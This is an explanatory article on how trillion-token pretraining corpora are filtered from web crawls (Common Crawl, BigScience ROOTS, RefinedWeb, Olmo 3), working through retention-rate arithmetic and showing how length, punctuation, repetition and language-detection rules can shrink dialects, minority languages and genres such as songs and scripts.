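# Semi-automated curation of trillion-token language-model corpora and its effects on fairness

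## What is a pretraining corpus, and how is text selected for it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of its development. Developers feed it an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that its predictions improve. Later stages use much less text to teach it to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

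Most of a corpus comes from the web, and much of the web is useless for training, such as duplicate pages, spam, menus and machine-generated lists. Developers therefore select text semi-automatically. People choose the sources, write the rules, label sample pages and set the cut-offs, and software applies those choices to every document. A rule about page length or a score for good prose can drop one group's pages more often than another's, even though it doesn't refer to any group. Because nobody reads the discarded pages, the loss goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it.

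### Tokens and the size of a corpus

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A token is a word or part of a word, with common words usually forming one token and rare words several. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a conversion of roughly 0.77 words per token.

By 2026, corpora of 20 trillion tokens were not unusual. In February, the data company DatologyAI described one built entirely from public sources in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). The Chinese retailer JD.com trained a fairly small model on 20.7 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Twenty trillion tokens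 of English prose would be about 15 trillion words.

These totals are hard to compare because they depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and on how often text is repeated. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with a strong Korean component, estimates that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers tested. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the unique text at 13.7 trillion, because some of it was used more than once.

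### Common Crawl

Most open corpora use Common Crawl as their raw material. It is a public archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit of the same name. Gil Elbaz founded the non-profit in 2007 so that researchers without their own crawling equipment could study the web. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes and grows by about one crawl a month. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came from filtered Common Crawl data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on some filtered version of the archive.

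In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that such an archive is not a random sample of the web. The crawl spread from a list of starting addresses that contributors supplied in 2008. It favours wikis, news sites, blogs and similar platforms, and it leans heavily towards English. The web itself is also skewed, because an active minority of users writes most of it, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented among those users.

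The crawler's method of choosing pages probably adds to this, because it prioritizes addresses with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-connected core of the web's link network. A forum that few other sites link to is therefore less likely to enter the archive than a national newspaper. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit addresses. No later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026).

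Successive crawls also overlap a good deal. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's 2.14 billion pages included only 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anyone who pools a decade of crawls will collect many copies of the same text.

### The stages of selection

Between the live web and the finished corpus lie eight stages, in roughly this order:

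1. In crawling, a program follows links from page to page and stores a copy of what it finds.
2. Text extraction strips out menus, advertisements and formatting code and leaves the main text.
3. Language identification assigns each page a language, so that developers can keep the languages they want.
4. Rules, or heuristic filters, drop pages that fail fixed tests such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines.
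5. Deduplication finds identical or nearly identical documents and keeps one of each.
6. Quality scoring uses a small trained model, the quality classifier, to rate each page by its likeness to examples of good text (the reference corpus), and developers drop or play down pages below some threshold.
7. Harm filtering removes pages by means of blocklists, which are lists of forbidden words or addresses, and toxicity classifiers, which score text for insult, hate or obscenity.
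8. In mixing, developers decide how much of each source, topic and language goes into training, and which text to repeat.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, has published counts for most of these stages along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Rule-based filters and language identification, which kept only English, reduced these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. After scoring and mixing, about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number, contributed text to the final training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Many of the removed documents were copies, so the share of distinct pages lost is smaller than 79 in 80.

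Developers apply these steps in different orders. Ettinger and colleagues first block addresses associated with spam and adult content, and identify languages only after most of the rules have run. Reflection starts by removing exact copies, which reduced Beam's raw pool from 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. It then sorts pages by subject so that it can filter mathematics, code and science differently from the rest. JD.com runs a classifier for prohibited content before deduplication and scores quality late in the process.

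When every filter is a fixed pass-or-fail test, the order of the filters does not affect which pages survive, because a page must pass all of them. Order does matter when a page's fate depends on which other pages remain. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, rank each page's quality score against the scores of other pages on the same topic, so a change to an earlier filter can change which pages fall into the bottom tier. Order also affects the count of pages removed at each stage. A Spanish page that is also too short will be counted under the length rule or language identification, depending on which runs first.

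Mixing can change the composition of a corpus as much as filtering does. For Olmo 3, the team trained many very small models, each on 3 billion tokens mixed in different proportions, and tested them on a set of tasks. It then fitted equations that predict test results from the proportions, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. For web text, this procedure sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages. When the team substituted tests that emphasised coding or question answering, the preferred mix changed to suit them. People therefore decide what the corpus should contain when they choose the tests, even though no one picks individual pages, and writing that doesn't improve the chosen scores will tend to end up with a smaller share.

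### Three kinds of unfairness

When people call a corpus unfair to a group, they may have any of three faults in mind.

One problem is that a corpus can contain too little text *by* members of a group. If a quality classifier gives low scores to African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, filtering will remove pages in AAL whatever their topic.

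A corpus can also contain too little text *about* a group. A blocklist containing the word "lesbian" would remove medical advice, court reports and memoirs along with pornography, regardless of who wrote them.

A corpus can also contain plenty of text about a group and still *misportray* it, because the text is stereotyped or hostile, or because outsiders wrote nearly all of it. Adding more text of the same kind does not fix this.

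A corpus can do well on one of these three aspects of representation and badly on another, so anyone proposing a remedy needs to specify which fault it addresses. Deleting hateful pages improves the portrayal of a group but reduces the amount of text about it. It may also remove some of the group's own writing if its members quote the insults aimed at them or use them among themselves. Adding encyclopedia articles about a minority people does little to increase the amount of text written by its members. Quality filters can cause at least two of these faults because, as Ziems and colleagues note, they often exclude both communities and topics.

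These properties of a corpus are distinct from harms to people. Ziems and colleagues sort such harms into quality-of-service harms, where a model works worse for some users than for others; representational harms, such as stereotyping and denigration; and allocational harms, where a model worsens inequality in opportunities and resources. A skewed corpus is a plausible cause of each, but developers also change a model's behaviour after pretraining, so linking a corpus to a harm requires separate evidence.

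### How filtering changes a group's share

The basic measurement is the retention rate, the share of documents that a filter keeps. Developers usually report it for the whole pool. In *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus that draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, the retention rate was 22.4% for the removal of exact duplicates and 94.5% for the address blocklist. A group that accounts for 1% of documents could have lost every page to the blocklist, which removed 5.5% of documents overall. Assessing fairness therefore requires calculating the rate separately for each group.

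Web pages seldom state who wrote them, so researchers who need to know which documents belong to a group use a group proxy. This is a measurable sign, such as a dialect score, a name or a web address, that stands in for the group of the author or subject.

Let *p* be the group's share of documents before a filter, r_B the retention rate for the group and r_A the rate for everyone else. Out of N documents the group begins with pN and keeps p·r_B·N. The others begin with (1 − p)N and keep (1 − p)·r_A·N. The group's new share is its survivors divided by all survivors:

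new share = p·r_B / (p·r_B + (1 − p)·r_A)

N cancels out, so a filter's effect on the group's share depends only on the ratio of the retention rates, r_B/r_A. A filter that keeps 40% of the group's pages and 50% of the rest has the same effect on the share as one that keeps 8% and 10%, because the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. When several filters are applied in sequence, their ratios multiply, provided that each is measured on the documents that survived the previous filter.

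In a hypothetical pool of a billion documents, 1% come from the group, and each of two filters keeps half of other people's text but only 40% of the group's.

| | Group's documents | Other documents | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 million | 990 million | 1.00% |
| After the first filter | 4 million | 495 million | 0.80% |
| After the second filter | 1.6 million | 247.5 million | 0.64% |

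Together, the two filters cut the group's share by over a third, though neither looks drastic by itself. Five such filters would reduce it to about 0.33%. Larger groups lose a smaller fraction of their share because their losses shrink the total more. A group that started with half of all documents would have 39% after the same two filters, a drop of about a fifth.

A ratio below 1 can occur even when no filter is at fault. One group's pages may contain more duplicates, or more spam that contains the proxy used to identify the group. A corpus can also be unrepresentative when the ratio is exactly 1, because that ratio only preserves the group's share of the crawl, which may already be far below its share of the population or of the people who will use the model.

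The same arithmetic applies to mixing, with the average number of times training uses each token in place of the retention rate. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, multilingual web text made up 12% of Beam's unique tokens. Training used these tokens 0.71 times on average, against almost 1.9 times for everything else, so they made up 5% of the text the model trained on.

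## Why can people no longer curate such a corpus by hand?

A corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains about 15 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need a billion hours to get through them, or 500,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. To finish within a year, a developer would have to employ half a million readers, whose wages at $15 an hour would come to $15 billion.

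Even skimming would take too long, because readers would have to go through the whole raw pool, including the pages that don't end up in the corpus. Spending ten seconds on each of the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3 started from would take about 700 million hours, or 350,000 working years.

The problem is fairly recent. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the 3.3 billion words used to train Google's BERT, released in 2018, with the 1.4 trillion tokens used for DeepMind's Chinchilla four years later. If the staff of a large office had divided BERT's corpus among themselves, they could have read it in a year.

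| Corpus | Words | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus (1960s) | 1 million | 67 hours |
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 110 working years |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | 35,000 working years |
| A 20-trillion-token corpus (2026) | about 15 trillion | 500,000 working years |

### What a random sample can find

The usual answer to a population too large to inspect is to draw a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the documents in a corpus is of some particular kind. One random document fails to be of that kind with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the reader needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

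n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The size of the corpus does not appear in this formula, so sampling works very well for common faults. If one page in ten consists of leftover menus, a sample of about 30 pages will probably reveal it, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. Sampling is far less practical for small groups. Researchers have measured a prevalence of 0.007% for AAL in one open corpus. At that rate, a reader needs about 43,000 documents to have the same chance of finding a single example, which takes some 1,400 hours at two minutes per document.

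A single example is almost no evidence of how a filter treats the group. To collect 100 examples, the reader would have to go through about 1.4 million documents, which would take 24 working years. Even then, a measured retention rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the reader could barely tell a filter that keeps 40% of the group's pages from one that keeps 50%.

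Curators also can't find every document they want to select by reading a sample. If 0.007% of the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 were of the kind they wanted, there would be about 220,000 of them. A reader who had found 100 in a sample would know that the rest existed but not where they were. Finding the rest takes software, and the software needs a group proxy to search for.

### From chosen texts to crawled ones

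The linguists who built the first electronic corpora chose texts to represent a language. For the Brown Corpus, Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis of Brown University decided how many samples should come from each of 15 categories, such as press reports, religion and science fiction, and then took 500 samples of American English printed in 1961. Anyone could look at the list and dispute the balance.

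Developers of language models turned to Wikipedia and to BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books, because the models needed long, coherent documents (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*). Neither source was a representative sample of any language. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, for instance, only 8.8–15% were women or girls.

As models grew, developers moved on to web crawls, then tried to recover some human judgement without much manual work. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, so Reddit's users in effect did the choosing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Other developers mixed crawled pages with books, technical papers and conversations,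 as in the Pile, a widely used open corpus from 2020. People still chose what went in, but they now chose whole collections, mostly ones that somebody had already digitised.

### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

The largest attempt to keep people in charge came from BigScience, an open research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face hosted in 2021 and 2022. BigScience used a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to train BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could identify 365 of them who contributed directly to the published results.

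The project's corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing corpus extracted from Common Crawl, and native speakers helped to filter it.

The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then, on the advice of language communities, expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the technical paper on the model, any group of three or more fluent participants could add another language if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing.

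Participants proposed sources through an online form, mainly at hackathons (short collective working sessions) held with groups such as Masakhane, a network for African language technology. The form had almost 40 items, including the region a text came from, who controlled it, its licence and whether it contained personal information. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 41 people submitted entries at these events, fewer than the organisers had hoped. Most of those who answered a later survey already belonged to BigScience or a partner organisation. By mid-December 2021 the catalogue had 192 entries, 71 of them without licence information. English and Spanish accounted for about half of the target languages recorded. The final catalogue listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language group.

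Participants also named particular websites, partly to widen the geographical range of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. Together with the catalogue, this produced 614 web domains. BigScience looked for them in 18 Common Crawl snapshots instead of crawling them itself, and found no match for 48 and no usable pages for another 27. It therefore could not include a site that Common Crawl had missed, even if a speaker had recommended it. After cleaning, the team also discarded every domain with less than 2 megabytes of text, a rule that works against small communities' sites.

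Participating speakers built a separate series of cleaning steps for each nominated source, using a tool that showed what each step did to sample pages. For one website, an early version deleted lines that recurred across pages, on the assumption that they were menus or advertisements, and only 7 megabytes survived. People who checked the samples saw that this step was deleting the articles themselves, because the site had changed its addresses and Common Crawl had stored the same article in several places. The team changed the pipeline to remove the repeated articles first, and 134 megabytes survived.

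For the crawled part, native speakers set the cut-off for each filter in their own language, and BigScience used only the 13 languages for which it could find people to do this. Speakers also pruned the word lists meant to catch pornographic spam, with instructions to keep only words that people always use sexually and to remove insults, words with medical or everyday uses, and all words for race or sexual orientation. With these settings, the filters removed 5% of the Basque documents, 17% of the English and 49% of the Bengali. These figures don't show whether the Bengali crawl contained more spam or its speakers set stricter cut-offs.

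Local expertise could improve the choice of text but could not supply text that nobody had digitised. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, at 485 gigabytes. All the African languages other than Arabic total about 0.4 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000 of the corpus. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. None of these African languages was among the 13 languages with filtered text from OSCAR.

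BigScience also wanted the people with a stake in the text to have some say over its use. Jernite and colleagues designed a Data Stewardship Organization in which rights holders, data hosts and model developers would share decisions. Contracts would specify what each host could do with the text. Their proposed principles included obtaining consent, sharing the rewards with the people whose language the models learn from, and giving local knowledge precedence in local decisions.

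The organisation was not fully in place when training began. In the meantime, BigScience asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could trace each text to its origin. Because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with owners, it could distribute only 223 of the 498 component datasets, although researchers later built a search tool for the corpus. The team had also developed a more thorough method of finding personal information, but it did not have time to assess its effects at that scale, so it used simple pattern matching for the crawled part.

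Training BLOOM took 384 graphics processors about three and a half months. The human effort is harder to estimate, since most contributors appear to have been volunteers. BigScience was never a legal entity, so it could not pay them and had no money for licence fees. Hugging Face supplied staff when deadlines approached, including one full-time and one part-time programme manager, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have accomplished as much without this help. They also acknowledge that a far smaller group could have trained a multilingual model on an existing crawl. The extra people brought inclusion, documentation and accountability.

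The sources nominated for BigScience's corpus fell about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its grant of computing time. BigScience added OSCAR partly to fill this gap and partly to keep BLOOM comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on Common Crawl. Even the 62% of the corpus that came from chosen sources was not all picked by hand, because it included computer code from GitHub and a ready-made Chinese web corpus, WuDao.

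No one read all of ROOTS either. Reading its English text alone would take one person some 2,700 working years, assuming about six bytes a word. Participants judged sources, settings and samples, and left individual documents to the software. A corpus of 20 trillion English tokens would fill about 90 terabytes, roughly 90 times as much text as the BigScience community selected. Later sources would probably yield less text for the same effort, since curators tend to add the largest archives first.

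### Should a corpus be no larger than its documentation?

Bender and colleagues conclude instead that if people cannot keep up with the corpus, developers should build a smaller one. They argue that size does not guarantee diversity. Access to the internet is uneven, harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and crawlers are less likely to find the blogs where those people may go instead, because few pages link to them. Filters then remove more text, and developers seldom measure what they have lost. Each stage favours people who were already well represented, so collecting more text in the same way will not correct the imbalance.

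"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that developers who collect text faster than anyone can describe it incur "documentation debt", meaning that the corpus is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, nobody can trace a model's faults to its data, and people harmed by the model have no recourse. The paper recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget can cover.

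*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), a retrospective study of BookCorpus, found that only 7,185 of the collection's 11,038 books were unique. BookCorpus is tiny compared with a web crawl, yet developers had used it for years without adequate documentation. A corpus's small size evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it, but BookCorpus was still small enough to examine once somebody tried.

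Larger corpora allow a different kind of documentation. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) covers C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Google had released, and provides some of the first documentation of a corpus that large. It also calls for developers to record what their filters remove. Software can count websites, dates and words across billions of pages, so developers can produce some of the missing documentation. But software can't provide the kind of knowledge that BigScience's speakers had, such as whether a word on a blocklist is also an everyday medical term.

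Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agrees with much of the paper but objects to its emphasis on size. *Stochastic Parrots* establishes that a large corpus is not *enough* to ensure diversity or quality, but Goldberg sees no reason to think that a large amount of good text would be worse than a small amount. This is a fair point about diversity, but it largely doesn't address the argument about accountability, because a large corpus of good text would still need documenting. Goldberg also argues that a model of language might legitimately reflect how people write, including their slurs. One commenter replied that web text is a distorted sample of how people write, so leaving it unfiltered would not achieve that aim.

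In practice, the prevailing reply was that more text made better models. Penedo and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis according to which a model the size of GPT-3 should train on at least 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times the size of the largest public English corpora at the time. Hand-curated sources could not supply that much, since each needs its own processing and yields relatively little text. The team therefore built RefinedWeb, a 5-trillion-token corpus, entirely from Common Crawl, using rules and strict removal of duplicates.

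Models trained on RefinedWeb clearly outperformed publicly available models trained on the Pile with the same amount of computing, and they matched the GPT-3 models in the team's own tests. These results undermined the belief that good models need hand-picked books and papers, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) uses them to justify training a whole family of models mainly on web text.

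These results do not settle the dispute over fairness. The tests were standard tasks in English, and a model could do well on them even if its corpus had lost nearly all its text in a minority dialect. Penedo and colleagues avoided machine-learned quality filters because these might introduce further bias. But their evidence concerns average performance, whereas Bender and colleagues asked whose language the corpus contains and who can check it. Both sides could be right, because unread web text can produce the more capable model and still leave some groups out.

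### What curators say stands in the way

Other dataset builders have had troubles like BigScience's. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets of text, images or both with fairness in mind. They reported that a lack of money and other resources hampered every stage of the work. Experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable at any reasonable price. One curator offered medical specialists $75 to $100 an hour to label scans and still struggled to recruit them. Funders would rather pay for a new dataset than maintain an old one. Another curator spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow automated collection.

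Professional incentives also discourage curation by hand. Several curators said that machine-learning researchers value work on models above work on data, and one doubted that developers would train on a fair dataset unless it was also very large. Careful selection is impractical at that size, so curators struggle to provide both. Another curator described a client who reasoned that if the product worked for 99% of customers, the last 1% did not matter.

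Some obstacles would remain even with a bigger budget. Curators looking for material from Africa and the Middle East found little of it online. Some could not learn who had labelled their data, because the firms supplying the workers kept that information confidential. Privacy and copyright rules differ between countries, and few curators had legal training. Curators also lack an agreed definition of fairness. One interviewee counted more than two dozen in the literature, and another noted that a team may have no fair benchmark against which to test a new dataset.

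Standard quality control can cause harm. When labellers disagree on a subjective question, taking the majority's answer discards the minority's view. One curator described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English".

The interviewees came mostly from North America and Europe, and all had already tried to build a fair dataset, so the study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are. Many of their datasets also differed in kind from a pretraining corpus. Still, BigScience reported the same shortages of money, staff and clear legal rights, and all three get worse as a corpus grows.

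### What people still do

Even the most automated pipeline depends on human choices. Penedo and colleagues wanted to avoid labour-intensive curation, but they still decided to keep only English, selected the filtering rules and wrote a list of words, weighted by severity, for identifying adult sites by their addresses. They also found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites on commonly used blocklists, so they adjusted the rules. Their approach differs from that of ROOTS in who made the choices and how often.

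| Decision | ROOTS | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 252 catalogued sources, nominated websites, code and one web crawl | Common Crawl only |
| Languages | 46, depending on which speakers took part | English |
| Filter settings | Native speakers set them for each language | One team set them for the whole corpus |
| Adult content | Word lists that speakers had pruned | 4.6 million blocked domains and a weighted word list for addresses |

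Unlike RefinedWeb, some pipelines use a quality classifier, which requires people to make further choices. They either supply labelled examples of good and bad pages or write a labelling prompt, which tells a language model how to label the examples. They then set the threshold for keeping a page and inspect samples of what the filter keeps. Careful teams also inspect samples of what it discards. Software applies these decisions, including any mistaken ones, to every page.

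This gives a few people great influence over a corpus they cannot read. Olmo 3 had 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication, and in a pool of that size, a threshold change that removes another 1% deletes 97 million documents. Inspecting samples is the main safeguard, but it protects small groups poorly. A team that reads 1,000 random documents before choosing a threshold has about a 7% chance of seeing any of a kind that makes up 0.007% of the pool.

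## How do rules and duplicate removal cut down the crawl?

Some pages never reach a filter because their owners ask Common Crawl's crawler not to collect them. A website can name unwanted crawlers in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers are supposed to check before they fetch anything else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, studied these files on the million most visited websites. Compliance is voluntary, but they cite two studies in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected the files.

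By September 2025, 9.5% of the sites barred Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% barred GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. About a quarter of the thousand most popular sites barred GPTBot, as did over 14% of news and politics sites and 4% of shopping sites. If news sites also bar Common Crawl more often than shopping sites do, its new crawls will contain relatively more sales copy and less journalism than its old ones.

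The study also estimated how much existing training text is now off limits to crawlers. FineWeb is Hugging Face's cleaned English extract of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is the part that a quality classifier rated as educational. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited sites, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those pages. Developers can still download the old copies, but anyone starting from new crawls would lack these sources. Average quality scores have not fallen so far, and the share of FineWeb's tokens good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

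Politically neutral sites were more likely than partisan ones to bar GPTBot. Among 3,668 news outlets, 58% of those rated neutral by the site Media Bias/Fact Check barred it, against 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. So did 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, but only 3.7% of those rated low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also placed some 15,000 sites on a scale by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a mixed audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side.

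It is less clear how far this has changed the corpora. The share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, but the study does not explain why. Its discussion section also cites much larger relative increases between the years before and after 2023, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. A shift of either size could affect how a corpus portrays people. The word "immigrant" tended to appear in the same sentence as "illegal" on the right-wing sites and "detention" on the left-wing sites.

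Developers could lose much more data if they also honoured websites' terms of service. According to earlier research that the study cites, robots.txt files restricted 5% of Google's C4 corpus, while terms of service restricted 45%. Some publishers, including *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block other crawlers, so a private corpus may contain journalism that open ones lack.

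### What each rule removed from Olmo 3

The pages Common Crawl fetches go through a series of fixed rules. Ettinger and colleagues published the number of pages each step removed for Olmo 3. The last column below gives each removal as a share of the pages that reached that step.

| Step | Pages removed (billions) | Share of raw pool | Share of pages reaching the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | 2.3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
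| Length | 103.4 | 40.4% | 41% |
| Symbols and letters | 56.5 | 22.1% | 38% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% | 34% |
| Line clean-up | 7.1 | 2.8% | 12% |
| English detector | 6.2 | 2.4% | 11% |
| Suspicious sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% | 19% |

The appendix with these figures gives the heuristics' share as 76%, but that covers only the first four rows. The line and sentence rules raise it to 82.4%, and the English detector brings the total removed to 84.8%. The counts also imply a starting pool of about 255.6 billion pages, slightly more than the reported 252.6 billion. These discrepancies are minor. Whichever figures are used, the length limits removed about two pages in five, about 45 times as many as the address blocklist.

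The whole run, including the time to compute quality scores, took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost roughly $11,300.

The address step drops a page if its web address contains a banned word or part of a word. These parts have to be chosen carefully, because banning "sex" would also drop pages with "Essex" in the address. The step takes little computation because the program doesn't have to read the page.

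### The Gopher and C4 rules

Many pipelines take their remaining rules from two sources. One is *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model. DeepMind chose simple, easily understood rules partly to limit bias. They drop a page if:

- it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words;
- its average word is shorter than 3 or longer than 10 characters;
- it has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, for every ten words;
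- over 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, or over 30% end with an ellipsis;
- over 20% of its words contain no letter of the alphabet;
- it contains fewer than two stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "with";
- too much of it repeats.

Several rules test for repetition. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a version in which a page fails if repeats make up more than 30% of its lines or 20% of its characters, or if a single repeated phrase fills more than 20% of it. These tests catch pages that list one product hundreds of times or are stuffed with keywords for search engines.

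The other source is C4. Its best-known rule deletes every line that does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, on the assumption that such lines are menus, buttons or headings. Other rules drop whole pages that contain a word from a blocklist, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

There is evidence that the rules work as intended. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. C4's punctuation rule alone gave better results than the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules, and combining it with all the Gopher rules worked best. The punctuation rule marked 22.7% of characters for removal, and the Gopher rules marked 15.2%. Parmar and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their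 2-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2% on standard tests after training on raw text, 58.9% once they had removed duplicates, and 59.5% once they had also applied the rules and a statistical quality filter.

Olmo 3's remaining rules work on lines and sentences. The line clean-up deletes stock phrases such as "items in cart" and lines with too many digits, then drops any page with little text left. The sentence rules, which come from Google's multilingual MADLAD-400 corpus, flag sentences that have many capitalised words or match a list of suspicious patterns. A page fails if it has fewer than five sentences or if the rules flag a fifth of its sentences.

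### How a program recognises English

The usual language detector is a version of fastText, a small and very fast text classifier from Facebook's research laboratory. Its most widely used version distinguishes 176 languages. It works roughly as follows:

1. It cuts each word into overlapping sequences of a few characters. "Thing", for example, contains "th", "hi", "thi" and "ing".
2. It looks up a short list of numbers for each sequence. Its developers set these numbers by training it on text in known languages.
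3. It averages the lists to get a single list for the whole page.
4. It combines the averages, using learned weights, into a score *z* for each language, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The standard formula for the last step is

P(English) = e^z(English) / (sum of e^z over all languages)

Suppose a page scores 3 for English, 2 for Scots and 0 for Dutch, and all other languages score too low to matter. The exponentials of the three scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probability of English is 20.1/28.5, or 0.71. The page is kept if this probability meets the developers' cut-off. *CuraWeb* requires 0.5 and Olmo 3 requires 0.65, so both would keep it. *MAP-Neo* (2024), an open Chinese and English model, requires 0.8 and would drop it.

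Pages that mix languages, or that spell English as people speak it, contain character sequences typical of more than one language, which tends to lower the probability a language detector assigns to English. A higher cut-off removes more foreign text but also more of these pages. Detectors are much less accurate for some languages than for others.

Olmo 3's English detector removed only 11% of the pages that reached it. That is surprisingly few, because only about half of the million most visited sites are in English, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a broadly similar mix of languages in a recent Common Crawl release. The earlier rules were designed for English and had probably already removed most of the text in other languages. Chinese and Japanese, for instance, do not put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces will find very few. The detector's 2.4%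 therefore greatly understates how much foreign-language text the pipeline discarded.

### Which kinds of writing do the rules favour?

The rules favour continuous prose in full sentences. *Dolma* lists a lack of "prose-like" content among the faults its filters should remove. Spam and menus lack such content, but so do many legitimate kinds of writing.

A song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus after each has 24 lines, and the second and third choruses repeat 8 of them. That is 33%, over the 30% limit, so the page fails. C4's rule would also delete any lines that lack full stops, as song lines often do.

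The line rules that Penedo and colleagues wrote for RefinedWeb can remove play scripts. These rules flag lines that contain a single word or consist mainly of capitals, and they drop the whole page if flagged lines hold more than 5% of its words. Many scripts print the speaker's name on its own line. If each name is one word and the speeches average fewer than 19 words, the names make up more than 5% of the words and the rules drop the script.

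| Rule | Typical limit | Legitimate writing at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 50 words | Captions, short poems, notices, forum replies |
| Punctuation at the end of lines | Delete the line | Verse, lyrics, recipes, chat |
| Repeated lines | 30% of lines | Songs, litanies |
| Bullet points | 90% of lines | Lists, glossaries |
| One-word or capitalised lines | 5% of the page's words | Scripts, interview transcripts |
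| Hash signs | One per ten words | Social media posts |
| Letters and symbols | 80% of words contain a letter | Mathematics, tables, code |
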